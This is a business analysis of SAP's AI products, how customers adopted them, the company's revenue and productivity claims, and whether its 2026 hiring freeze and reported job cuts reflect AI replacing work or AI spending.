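SAP has released hundreds of AI features since January 2024, but there is little evidence that customers used the early ones much. In May 2026 its executives said publicly that they had changed direction. The replacement products became generally available only that autumn, shortly before Bloomberg reported the new job cuts, so the earlier products are the main basis for judging the 2024 investment claim.

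### From an assistant to agents

SAP's best-known AI product is Joule, an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language. A shop manager can ask Joule about an order instead of searching for the right screen. SAP introduced Joule in September 2023, four months before announcing the restructuring, so the program may have funded its expansion but not its initial development.

At the end of 2025, SAP (2026) counted 350 AI features and more than 2,400 Joule skills, which are single tasks that Joule can perform. Some features are quite small. According to SAP's product update for early 2026, one turns a PDF into a sales order, and another explains a fixed-asset calculation to an accountant. The totals show how much SAP had built, but not how much people used it.

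Agents do more of the work themselves than assistants do. If a user asks about a missing payment, an assistant might find the invoice, while an agent could match the payment to the invoice, correct the records and pass doubtful cases to a person. SAP (2025) announced two such agents for finance departments in the second half of 2025.

In May 2026 SAP relaunched its AI products under the name "Autonomous Enterprise". The new range has four main parts:

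- **Joule Work** is a single screen where employees describe what they want done, whichever SAP program the task involves.
- **Joule Assistants** each cover one area of work, such as purchasing, and draw on several agents.
- **The Autonomous Suite** combines SAP's business applications with these assistants and agents.
- **The Business AI Platform** gives the agents access to company data. It includes Joule Studio, a tool customers use to build their own agents.

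Klein told investors in July that SAP would release close to 50 assistants by the end of September, according to the transcript from Stock Alarm (2026), a financial data site. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that Joule Studio, Joule Work and the platform were all generally available by late October. Industriemagazin's *SAP setzt auf 300 KI-Agenten* puts the number of agents at 300. SAP expects 400 by the end of the year, although the two figures may not count the same things.

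Customers can buy a product once it is generally available, but many take months to start using it. In its October press release, SAP (2026) presented Novartis as one of the customers for whom the new products were "already driving measurable value". However, the Novartis procurement chief it quoted said his company had only recently launched a pilot of one assistant, and he described the time it would save his staff as a "vision".

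### How SAP wants to charge for agents

AI agents could reduce SAP's income from ordinary subscriptions. Many business software contracts charge by the number of users, so a customer whose agents do the bookkeeping may need licenses for fewer bookkeepers.

Klein's answer is to charge for what an agent achieves. He told investors in July that SAP could "completely reset the price level", because customers have no older product to compare an agent's price with. One of his examples was PwC, which chose SAP's AI for a billing task that used to take 35 minutes and would now take five. SAP could ask for a share of what the 30 minutes saved are worth, though PwC would save money only if its staff spent the time on something useful.

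SAP also sells AI features through prepaid credits called AI units. *SAP in a dilemma*, an analysis on the technology site it-daily, criticizes "license toll stations" and says users are growing more sceptical and may be giving up independence for untested agents.

In July a Goldman Sachs analyst asked when SAP's AI would start to bring in money. Klein cited strong customer interest and later said he hoped AI revenue would accelerate over the next 12 months. Asam called the new products "still at an early stage". In January 2024 he had also told investors that the benefits would come in later years.

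### AI in the contract and AI in use

SAP's adoption figures mostly describe contracts. Business AI was included in two-thirds of cloud order entry (the value of new cloud contracts) in the last quarter of 2025, according to SAP's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results*. In July 2026, Klein said AI and Business Data Cloud (SAP's data product) were "key pillars" of more than 90% of the 50 largest deals.

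Suppose a manufacturer signs a €10 million contract for accounting and payroll software that includes €200,000 of AI. If SAP counts the whole contract, all €10 million goes into the share that "includes AI", although AI makes up 2% of the price. The figure doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the AI, and the manufacturer may have accepted it as part of a discount on the software it wanted.

The two percentages also can't show a trend, because the first covers the value of all cloud orders, while the second covers only 50 deals and combines AI with a data product.

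| SAP's figure | Date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 350 AI features | End of 2025 | Whether customers use them |
| AI in two-thirds of cloud order entry | Q4 2025 | How much of the money was for AI |
| AI and data products in over 90% of the 50 largest deals | Q2 2026 | What smaller customers bought |
| Consultants working on AI with over 2,000 customers | July 2026 | How many projects are in daily use |
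| Hundreds of customers with new subscriptions that include Joule | Q3 2026 | How many of their employees use it |

None of these figures measures active users, the people who used a product within a given period, such as the past month. In July, Klein mentioned 350 million end users, but those are the people who use SAP's software and could in principle use Joule Work.

AI revenue would be a better measure, because customers eventually stop paying for things they don't use. SAP's quarterly statement splits cloud revenue into its core ERP products, extensions and infrastructure, with no separate line for AI. Some of the AI revenue may be hard to separate, since SAP bundles AI with other software. But if SAP's AI sales were impressive, it would have good reason to publish them, particularly while its shares were falling.

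SAP's overall sales also don't show whether AI was bringing in many additional customers. Excluding currency effects, its backlog of contracted cloud revenue was growing by 25% at the end of 2025 and 26% in June 2026. Up to one percentage point of the June figure came from buying Reltio. Growth was therefore roughly steady, but it might have slowed without AI.

Klein justifies the AI investment on different grounds, saying it persuades customers to move to the cloud. *SAP delivers record quarterly revenue* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him calling AI "the main driver" of such moves in the third quarter of 2026. If he is right, AI could pay for itself through cloud subscriptions even before many people use it. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Wheatley that the record revenue strongly validated SAP's AI strategy.

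But customers have another reason to move. SAP is ending support for its older ERP software, and Asam told investors that by 2030 this business would be "basically zero anyhow". A company may well consider AI when it chooses a replacement, but it would have to replace its system by then anyway. The record quarter also came too early to be a test of products that were just going on sale.

The best evidence of use is a handful of customer projects. Klein said an agent developed with Amadeus, a travel technology company, had cleared about 40,000 incorrect payment transactions. At Lemvigh-Müller, a Danish wholesaler, agents check purchase orders, and more than 90% go through without human intervention. SAP picked these examples because they went well, but they describe specific, finished work. Both projects also took a good deal of custom effort. SAP built the first agent with Amadeus, and the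 IT services company NTT DATA helped deploy the second.

SAP has moved staff to this kind of work. In July, more than 3,000 of its consultants, about 16% of its services staff, were helping customers adopt AI. Klein blamed a slight fall in services revenue on their reassignment. The part of the investment claim about moving people towards AI is therefore well supported. SAP's new cloud packages also include a commitment to get customers using AI assistants and agents within a year, which suggests that customers who buy AI don't usually start using it by themselves.

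### What went wrong with the first products

Bloomberg reported in November that SAP's earlier AI products had run into problems with customers. Dina repeats this without saying what the problems were. SAP did not address the problems in its reply to Bloomberg, but its executives had already described several in public.

SAP promised Joule Studio, its tool for building AI agents, for the end of 2025, but later expected to release it generally in the third quarter of 2026. Manoj Swaminathan, the product chief for SAP's business applications, said the tool's adoption had been "minimal compared to what we'd like" and that it had struggled with more complex agents. His remarks appear in *SAP's AI Tools Miss Adoption Targets*, a poor source because it is an unsigned repost of an article it credits to the trade publication InfoWorld. They concern only Joule Studio, so they don't show that few people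 used Joule itself. Still, the admission is unusually frank for an executive with good reason to praise the product.

Klein told investors in July that SAP's developers had gone through a "learning curve" over the previous two years in building "accurate and reliable AI". Reliability is especially important in SAP's software because a wrong answer can lead to a wrong payment or a false entry in the accounts. Those two years cover most of the time since the 2024 restructuring program began, so moving money and staff to AI was evidently not enough to produce dependable products quickly.

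SAP's requirement that customers move to the cloud to use its AI was another obstacle, because many large customers still run its software on their own computers. According to *SAP knickt ein* ("SAP caves in"), an article in a German investor magazine (Friedrich, 2026), SAP loosened the requirement in September 2026, probably in part to avoid losing large customers to Microsoft. The change weakens Klein's argument about cloud moves, since customers who can get AI without moving have less reason to move.

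Some of the difficulties lie with SAP's customers. Klein said that companies with poor data and complicated old systems had concluded that, in their present state, "AI is going nowhere". This explanation suits SAP, which earns money by modernising those systems. But it is plausible, because an agent can't reliably pay suppliers if the records list the same supplier under three names.

In October, DSAG, which represents SAP customers in German-speaking countries, called for dependable AI roadmaps instead of visions, according to Inside IT's *DSAG fordert Roadmaps statt KI-Visionen* (2026). Netzwoche's *SAP proklamiert das autonome Unternehmen, SAP-User würdigen Wahlfreiheit* (2026) reports that users welcomed having more choice, while DSAG asked how companies could still set their own pace. DSAG negotiates with SAP for its members, so it has reason to press for more. Its demand suggests frustration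 over timing and planning more than a lack of interest in AI.

At a meeting of Swiss SAP customers in November, firms presented AI projects, but some had yet to find a business case, according to Inside IT's *Schweizer SAP-Kunden erwarten mehr als KI-Versprechen* (2026). Clients also regularly ask whether an AI model could send their data somewhere unsuitable, Asam told Reuters in October, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026).

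Bloomberg's sources most likely meant the reliability problems and the limits of the early tools, since SAP executives had admitted both. The complaints about price and planning apply to the new products too.

Analysts have been more favorable about the 2026 products. Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) called the Autonomous Enterprise credible but warned of "concentration risk", the danger of relying too heavily on one supplier. Forrester praised company memory, a feature that learns a customer's rules from sources such as process descriptions and email approvals. But when SAP announced the feature, no customer had publicly reported using it in its daily business.

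SAP doesn't seem to expect customer satisfaction to change quickly. Its satisfaction score among cloud customers was 75% in 2025, and it forecasts 75% to 76% for 2026.

### Klein's case for SAP's data

Klein argues that SAP has an advantage over AI companies because it already holds its customers' business records and the rules for handling them. A general language model lacks information such as which manager must approve a purchase or which of two prices is current. According to Färbinger's summary of Klein's argument in *AI agents in Composable ERP* (2026), a model without that context tends to produce made-up answers. In May, Klein complained in his Fortune commentary, *SAP CEO* (2026), that the AI race was turning into a contest over interfaces and that much of the market was ignoring how businesses operate.

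SAP spent heavily in 2026 to strengthen this advantage. It bought Reltio, whose software cleans up and connects records from different systems, for €1,076 million, more than the nearly €1 billion Klein had planned to spend on AI development over two years from 2024. Klein told investors that SAP had lacked such a product for data from other companies' software. In July SAP also completed its purchases of Prior Labs and Dremio, which gives agents access to such data without copying it.

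Prior Labs develops AI models that make predictions from tables, such as which customers will pay late. Klein claims accuracy of up to 99%, but that figure means little unless we know the task. If 99 of 100 customers pay on time, a model that predicts that everyone will pay on time is also 99% accurate. Asam argued more convincingly that SAP probably has the largest collection of business tables anywhere, and that AI companies can't find them on the public internet. But the tables belong to SAP's customers, so SAP would normally need their agreement to train models on them.

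Customers can also let other companies' agents work with their SAP data. Tredger reports that SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, promised in October that outside agents would be fully compatible with SAP's. Herzig said customers had told SAP they saw no need to build an agent where SAP already offered one. This openness makes SAP's software easier to combine with other products, but SAP has to compete on quality because it no longer has exclusive access to the data. In its autumn product guide, SAP (2026) planned to let outside agents use Joule's agents, so SAP could still earn something when a customer's staff work mainly in another company's assistant. E3 Magazine, a publication for SAP users, warns that SAP could become an interchangeable supplier of infrastructure if it fails to turn its data into something customers can't get elsewhere.

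Some of the competitors also supply SAP, which offers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in its own products. SAP announced a partnership with Anthropic in May. Three months later, Klein said SAP had a problem if its AI did not understand business processes better than an agent built with Anthropic. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *SAP-Chef zu KI-Transformation* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SAP must now prove it can deliver AI. By late September he was speaking of a "unique advantage", according to LKZ's *SAP-Chef sieht historische Wachstumschance durch KI-Produkte* (2026).

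Klein's measure is a good one because it would show whether SAP's data improves its agents or only gives SAP something to sell. The accuracy figures he has given investors don't include that comparison.

Investors became less worried about AI competitors during 2026. Their fears had pushed SAP's shares below €130 in July, but the shares had risen by more than half by October, according to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026). The recovery began before the new products were generally available, so it reflects expectations and SAP's cloud results more than customers' experience with the products.

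### The board changes of 2026

SAP reorganised its executive board twice in 2026. In April, Thomas Saueressig took over sales so that Klein could concentrate on AI. In June, SAP divided up product and engineering and gave Klein and the chief operating officer oversight of AI products (Stanciuc, 2026, *SAP hands AI product oversight to its CEO and COO*). SAP said it wanted to bring the people who set its AI strategy closer to the teams building the products.

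Klein then took over most of the duties of Muhammad Alam, the product chief. Alam did not renew his contract, which ends in March 2027. In November Saueressig said he would leave to run Ionos, a German cloud provider. By March, two of SAP's six board members will have left.

SAP changed its approach to AI before either reorganisation. At the company's Sapphire conference in May 2026, Klein said the change had come "around eight or nine months ago", according to Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* (2026). That would have been August or September 2025, about when Bloomberg published a feature titled *The AI Threat to Europe’s Most Valuable Software Company* (2025). SAP began to talk less about the technology and more about results for customers. The board changes appear to carry out that decision.

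Alam's departure is the better evidence that the first attempt had disappointed Klein. A chief executive who is happy with his product chief has little reason to take over most of that person's work, especially in the area he considers most important. But Alam may have had his own reasons for leaving, and Klein might have wanted direct control of AI no matter who ran products.

Saueressig's departure is much weaker evidence about the products. He had just been given a larger job, and he is leaving to run another company, which is a common reason for a board member to go. But SAP will now need a new sales chief less than a year after the last change, just as its salespeople have to learn to charge for results.

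Sales and product development are also the main targets of the job cuts that Bloomberg reported. The size of these two areas alone could explain that, but SAP was already reorganising both when the reports appeared. It may want to cut jobs there because it is changing what it builds and how it sells, even where AI can't yet do the work.

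## What AI has changed in SAP's own work

SAP's executives say AI has made its developers, support staff and consultants much more productive. Some gain is likely, and AI now resolves a fifth of SAP's support tickets on its own. But SAP has not shown that it can do the same work with fewer people. In July 2026 it began limiting hiring and travel while spending more on AI, so it may be cutting jobs to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do those jobs.

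### The gains SAP reports

Klein gave investors most of the figures in April 2026, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *SAP Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). The table also includes his July figures from Stock Alarm, a sales figure from Futurum Group's *SAP Q3 FY 2025* and one from the slides that SAP (2026) showed financial analysts in May.

| Work | Reported gain | How SAP measured it |
|---|---|---|
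| Software development | Around 30% | Not stated |
| Customer support | AI resolves 20% of tickets alone; productivity up 12% | Ticket count; productivity method not stated |
| Consulting | One day saved per week | Not stated |
| Sales | Over 30%, from AI deal reviews and wider AI use | Not stated |
| Marketing campaigns | 83,000 hours saved | Period not stated |
| Functions across SAP | Over 20% | "Internal management metrics" |

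Klein put the gain for developers at "over 30%" in April, "up to 30%" in his prepared remarks in July, and an average of 30% when he answered questions on the same call. If 30% is the most any team gained, the average is almost certainly lower. He didn't say whether the figure was based on lines of code, finished tasks or developers' own estimates of the time they saved. Someone still has to review and test the extra code, so faster coding may not bring a product out any sooner.

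The evidence from SAP's own releases is mixed. In May SAP told analysts that a Joule agent could go from idea to general availability in under 10 days. In July Klein gave "under three weeks" as a target for delivering a complete agent, though the two figures may cover different steps. However, Joule Studio, the tool for building agents, came out many months late.

The evidence is strongest for support. If the fifth of tickets that AI resolves alone took as much work as the others, staff could handle 25% more tickets. SAP reports a gain of 12%, which means AI saves about 11% of the work. AI is probably resolving mostly easy tickets, or staff are spending some of the saved time checking its suggestions on the rest. Klein said support and service teams were handling far more tickets without a proportional increase in headcount, so SAP seems to have used the gain mainly to keep up with demand.

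SAP has about 18,700 services employees, so the MarketBeat transcript must be mistaken when it quotes Klein as saying "more than 80,000 colleagues in services". If all 18,700 saved a day a week, or 20% of their time, SAP would gain the time of about 3,700 consultants. The saved time may have helped SAP move more than 3,000 consultants to customers' AI projects without enlarging its services workforce. SAP may also have turned down other work, which would fit the slight fall in services revenue.

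The 83,000 hours saved on marketing campaigns equal about 52 full-time jobs at 1,600 working hours a year, or 0.2% of sales and marketing staff.

There is less information about administration. SAP (2025) lists screening applicants, explaining payslips and forecasting which employees might leave among its uses of AI in personnel work, but reports no savings from them. SAP's administrative workforce has grown by more than 10% since 2023.

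### From faster work to fewer jobs

If a ten-hour task takes 20% less time, the employee saves two hours. The employer can ask for more work or, if enough employees save time, manage with fewer people. Meetings can also take up the saved time.

The next table assumes that AI makes 100 developers 30% more productive at the tasks it helps with.

| What happens | Developers needed |
|---|---|
| AI helps with all their work, and output stays the same | 77 |
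| AI helps only with coding, 40% of their time, and output stays the same | 91 |
| AI helps with all their work, and the company wants 30% more software | 100 |
| The saved time goes on meetings or waiting for reviews | 100 |

SAP had 38,309 full-time equivalents in research and development in June 2026. If AI made them about 30% more productive in all their work, SAP could produce the same output with about 8,800 fewer. If AI helped only with coding, and coding made up 40% of their work, SAP could do so with about 3,500 fewer. The 40% is an invented figure, but by this calculation AI could in principle account for much of a 10,000-job program.

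SAP's research and development headcount grew by 1,135 in the year to June. Its developers had more work because customers wanted AI agents and the company still had a backlog of ordinary features to build.

In July Klein told investors that, with productivity gains averaging 30%, there was "no need anymore now to hire additional people" in development, apart from a few experts. This is his clearest statement of the efficiency claim, but he forecast only that the department would stop growing. Four months later, Bloomberg reported that SAP wanted to cut jobs there.

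SAP has hinted at larger reductions. On its May slide about staff, it wrote "1 for 3 FTE" and described this as a productivity gain "in certain areas" combined with priority for hiring AI talent. That could mean hiring one person where three used to work. SAP didn't name the areas or define the ratio on the slide, so readers can't tell how many jobs it affects.

Klein's other remarks do not make clear whether he expects fewer employees or different ones. Asked in 2025 whether SAP would need as many developers, salespeople and consultants, he answered "definitely not with the job profiles that they have today", according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 Raconteur reported that SAP was encouraging employees to create new functions for themselves.

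### What the €2 billion target counts

SAP wants its internal use of AI to be worth about €2 billion a year by the end of 2028. In January 2026 it called this sum "cost efficiencies", according to Quartr's *SAP (SAP) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). In April Klein said that using AI internally had "a direct impact on our top and bottom-line financials". Three weeks later, the May slides called the €2 billion "value potential". A footnote said that it included cost avoidance and was "Not P&L relevant", meaning that investors shouldn't expect to see it in the profit and loss account.

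Cost avoidance is money a company would otherwise have spent. If a support team of 100 gets 12% more tickets and uses AI to handle them instead of hiring 12 more people, the company counts 12 salaries as avoided, although the team's costs are the same as before and nobody has left.

SAP said in May 2026 that it had realised a "triple digit million" value from AI, the same range Klein had forecast in July 2024. Even €999 million, the top of that range, would cover the cost of 10,000 employees only if each cost less than €100,000 a year, and part of the value is avoided spending. So, by SAP's own count, AI had probably not replaced the work of 10,000 people by then.

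SAP's 2028 target of €2 billion in savings would cover 10,000 employees at €200,000 each. If SAP is basing the cuts on that target, it is relying on savings it expects to make over the next two years.

### The July 2026 limits on hiring and travel

On 1 July 2026 SAP's board told employees that the company would "exclusively focus new hiring on selected profiles only, mainly core AI roles". The company also stopped internal travel unrelated to AI development and planned to spend less with suppliers. A spokesperson said customer-facing work and critical AI projects would stay fully funded, according to The Next Web's *SAP freezes hiring and travel to shovel cash into AI* (2026).

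The board's email linked the limits to AI spending, describing them as "balancing where we invest and where we save". 404 Media's *Software Giant SAP Stops Most Travel and Hiring* attributes them more narrowly to the soaring cost of AI. But PYMNTS's *SAP Hiring Less as It Focuses on Core AI Jobs* quotes the email at greater length, and the investments it lists include new products and acquisitions. The email is therefore good evidence that SAP was saving to pay for AI in general, but weaker evidence that its employees' AI use was the main cost. In August an employee told 404 Media that the limits were still in force and that SAP was rolling out a new AI tool to the whole company.

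SAP has limited hiring and travel before for other reasons, but the exemption for AI was new in 2026. Fortune (2017) reported that SAP imposed limits in July 2017, after profit fell short of forecasts, but kept hiring developers and salespeople. ERP Today's *SAP moves first to control costs in wake of economic uncertainty* describes another freeze, probably in 2022, that SAP blamed on the economy.

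SAP's workforce grew at first despite the 2026 limits, adding 1,057 full-time equivalents between the end of June and the end of September. SAP completed two acquisitions in July, and some new employees had probably accepted their offers before the freeze.

### Are the cuts paying for AI?

SAP's development costs rose much faster than its development headcount in the second quarter of 2026. On the July call, UBS analyst Michael Briest pointed out that costs were up 14% on a year earlier and headcount only 3%. In the first quarter, both had risen 2%. Klein attributed the gap to a few highly paid hires and to spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. AI suppliers charge by the token, and Klein said SAP's developers used the most.

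That spending could still be worthwhile. Staff grew by 3% and costs by 14%, so each developer would have to produce about 11% more to keep the cost of a given amount of software the same. If output per developer rose by 30% over the year, that cost fell by about 15%. But the 30% gain SAP reports may have built up over a longer period, since Klein was already claiming it in April.

Klein also said SAP would hire "nowhere near" as many people in 2026 as it had planned. For 2027, he said, it was balancing AI use against headcount so that costs would grow only 80% to 90% as fast as revenue. This is the best evidence that AI spending and salaries come out of the same budget. When SAP limits total cost growth, a larger AI bill leaves less for staff, even if AI hasn't replaced anyone's work.

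But the limit is too loose to force 10,000 job cuts by itself. If revenue grows 11%, as it did in the second quarter, costs can rise by about 9% to 10%. SAP's costs are running at about €28 billion a year, so it could spend at least €2.4 billion more. Pay rises and growing cloud costs would use up part of that, but AI would have to become very expensive before SAP needed to cut thousands of jobs to stay within the limit.

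SAP also told analysts in May that its internal use of AI returned more than ten times the investment. If that ratio applies to the €2 billion target, AI would cost less than about €200 million a year, equal to the pay of 2,000 people at €100,000 each. It is odd to restrict travel because of the cost of such a profitable investment. Either SAP left much of its AI spending out of the ratio, or the savings it counts don't produce enough cash to cover that spending.

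SAP's wider AI spending is easier to connect with the limits. Marchandon (2026) reported in *SAP trims 2026 profit goal, signalling cost of AI push* that SAP cut its 2026 profit forecast by €0.1 billion in July because of acquisitions in data and AI. Spending on those acquisitions, new data scientists and product development would give SAP reason to save elsewhere even if employees' AI use cost little.

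### Cloud, investors and age

SAP was replacing one kind of job with another long before generative AI. In 2015 it planned to cut about 2,250 jobs and create about 2,200 in growth areas such as the cloud, and it had done much the same the year before, according to Fortune (2015). Its personnel chief said the cuts were meant to refocus the company, not to reduce costs. SAP gave a similar explanation for its 2024 program, with Business AI as the growth area.

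The cloud shift could still make jobs selling and supporting older products redundant. SAP's ageing workforce is another reason for a program, since early retirement lets the company replace expensive employees near the end of their careers. The ages of the people who left in 2024 and 2025 fit that explanation.

Neither explanation accounts well for the timing. In July 2025, SAP still planned to cut 1% to 2% of jobs a year instead of running large programs, according to heise. Cutting 10,000 jobs at once would equal about four and a half to nine years of those cuts. The cloud shift and the age of SAP's staff can't have changed much in 16 months, but AI tools, SAP's spending on them and its share price all changed a great deal.

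SAP's shares fell 28% in the first three months of 2026 as investors worried that AI would replace subscription software. Bloomberg's *SAP CEO Klein Reorganizes Board to Focus on Developing AI* (2026) described investors as fleeing subscription software companies. If pressure from investors led to the job cuts, AI caused them by threatening SAP's future sales, even if it does none of the employees' work. The shares had partly recovered before the cuts became public, so the pressure was less urgent but had not gone away.

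These explanations can all be partly true. The table lists the pattern that each would lead one to expect from a program in 2027.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| AI has replaced work | Cuts follow the tasks AI does; output holds up without contractors or replacement hires |
| SAP needs money for AI | AI spending rises as salaries fall; cuts can fall on any department |
| Cloud shift | Cuts concentrate on older products and their support |
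| Investor pressure | SAP sets a savings target first and divides it among departments |
| Ageing workforce | Leave offers depend on age; younger people fill many of the posts |

The quotas that WirtschaftsWoche's insider described fit investor pressure and the need for money slightly better than replacement by AI.

### Why 2024 may be a poor guide

AI tools are far more capable than they were when SAP announced its 2024 program. At the time, Klein talked about faster coding and contract checks, according to Breakingviews. Programmers then mostly used AI to suggest code or answer questions. SAP's engineers now use tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can write, run and correct code for a whole task. The lack of evidence that AI replaced jobs in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what it could replace in 2027.

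General coding tools also used to work poorly with SAP's own software. In May SAP published a test of 60 runs in which Claude Code had an error rate of about 60% when finding and using SAP's programming interfaces. The error rate was zero when Joule Studio was added. SAP designed this small test itself, but if the result holds up in ordinary work, developers could gain much more from AI now that the new Joule Studio is available.

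Most of SAP's figures also predate its wider use of AI. Only 4,000 employees were using Joule Work in July, before the company-wide rollout. Gains in sales and administration could have grown considerably since then. A program that starts in January 2027 would also probably run into 2028, when the tools should be even better.

If SAP cuts jobs because it expects those gains and the gains don't arrive, the remaining staff will have to do the extra work. SAP's own research gives some reason for caution. According to Fore, 72% of top executives in SAP's survey of employees and managers said most organisations that claimed to transform work with AI were just automating existing jobs faster.

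SAP probably has better data than it has published. Asam told investors in July that the company could see in detail who was using which AI tool and what output resulted. If SAP announces cuts in January, it could support the efficiency claim by publishing how many tickets each support employee handled and how much finished software each development team released before and after the new tools arrived.
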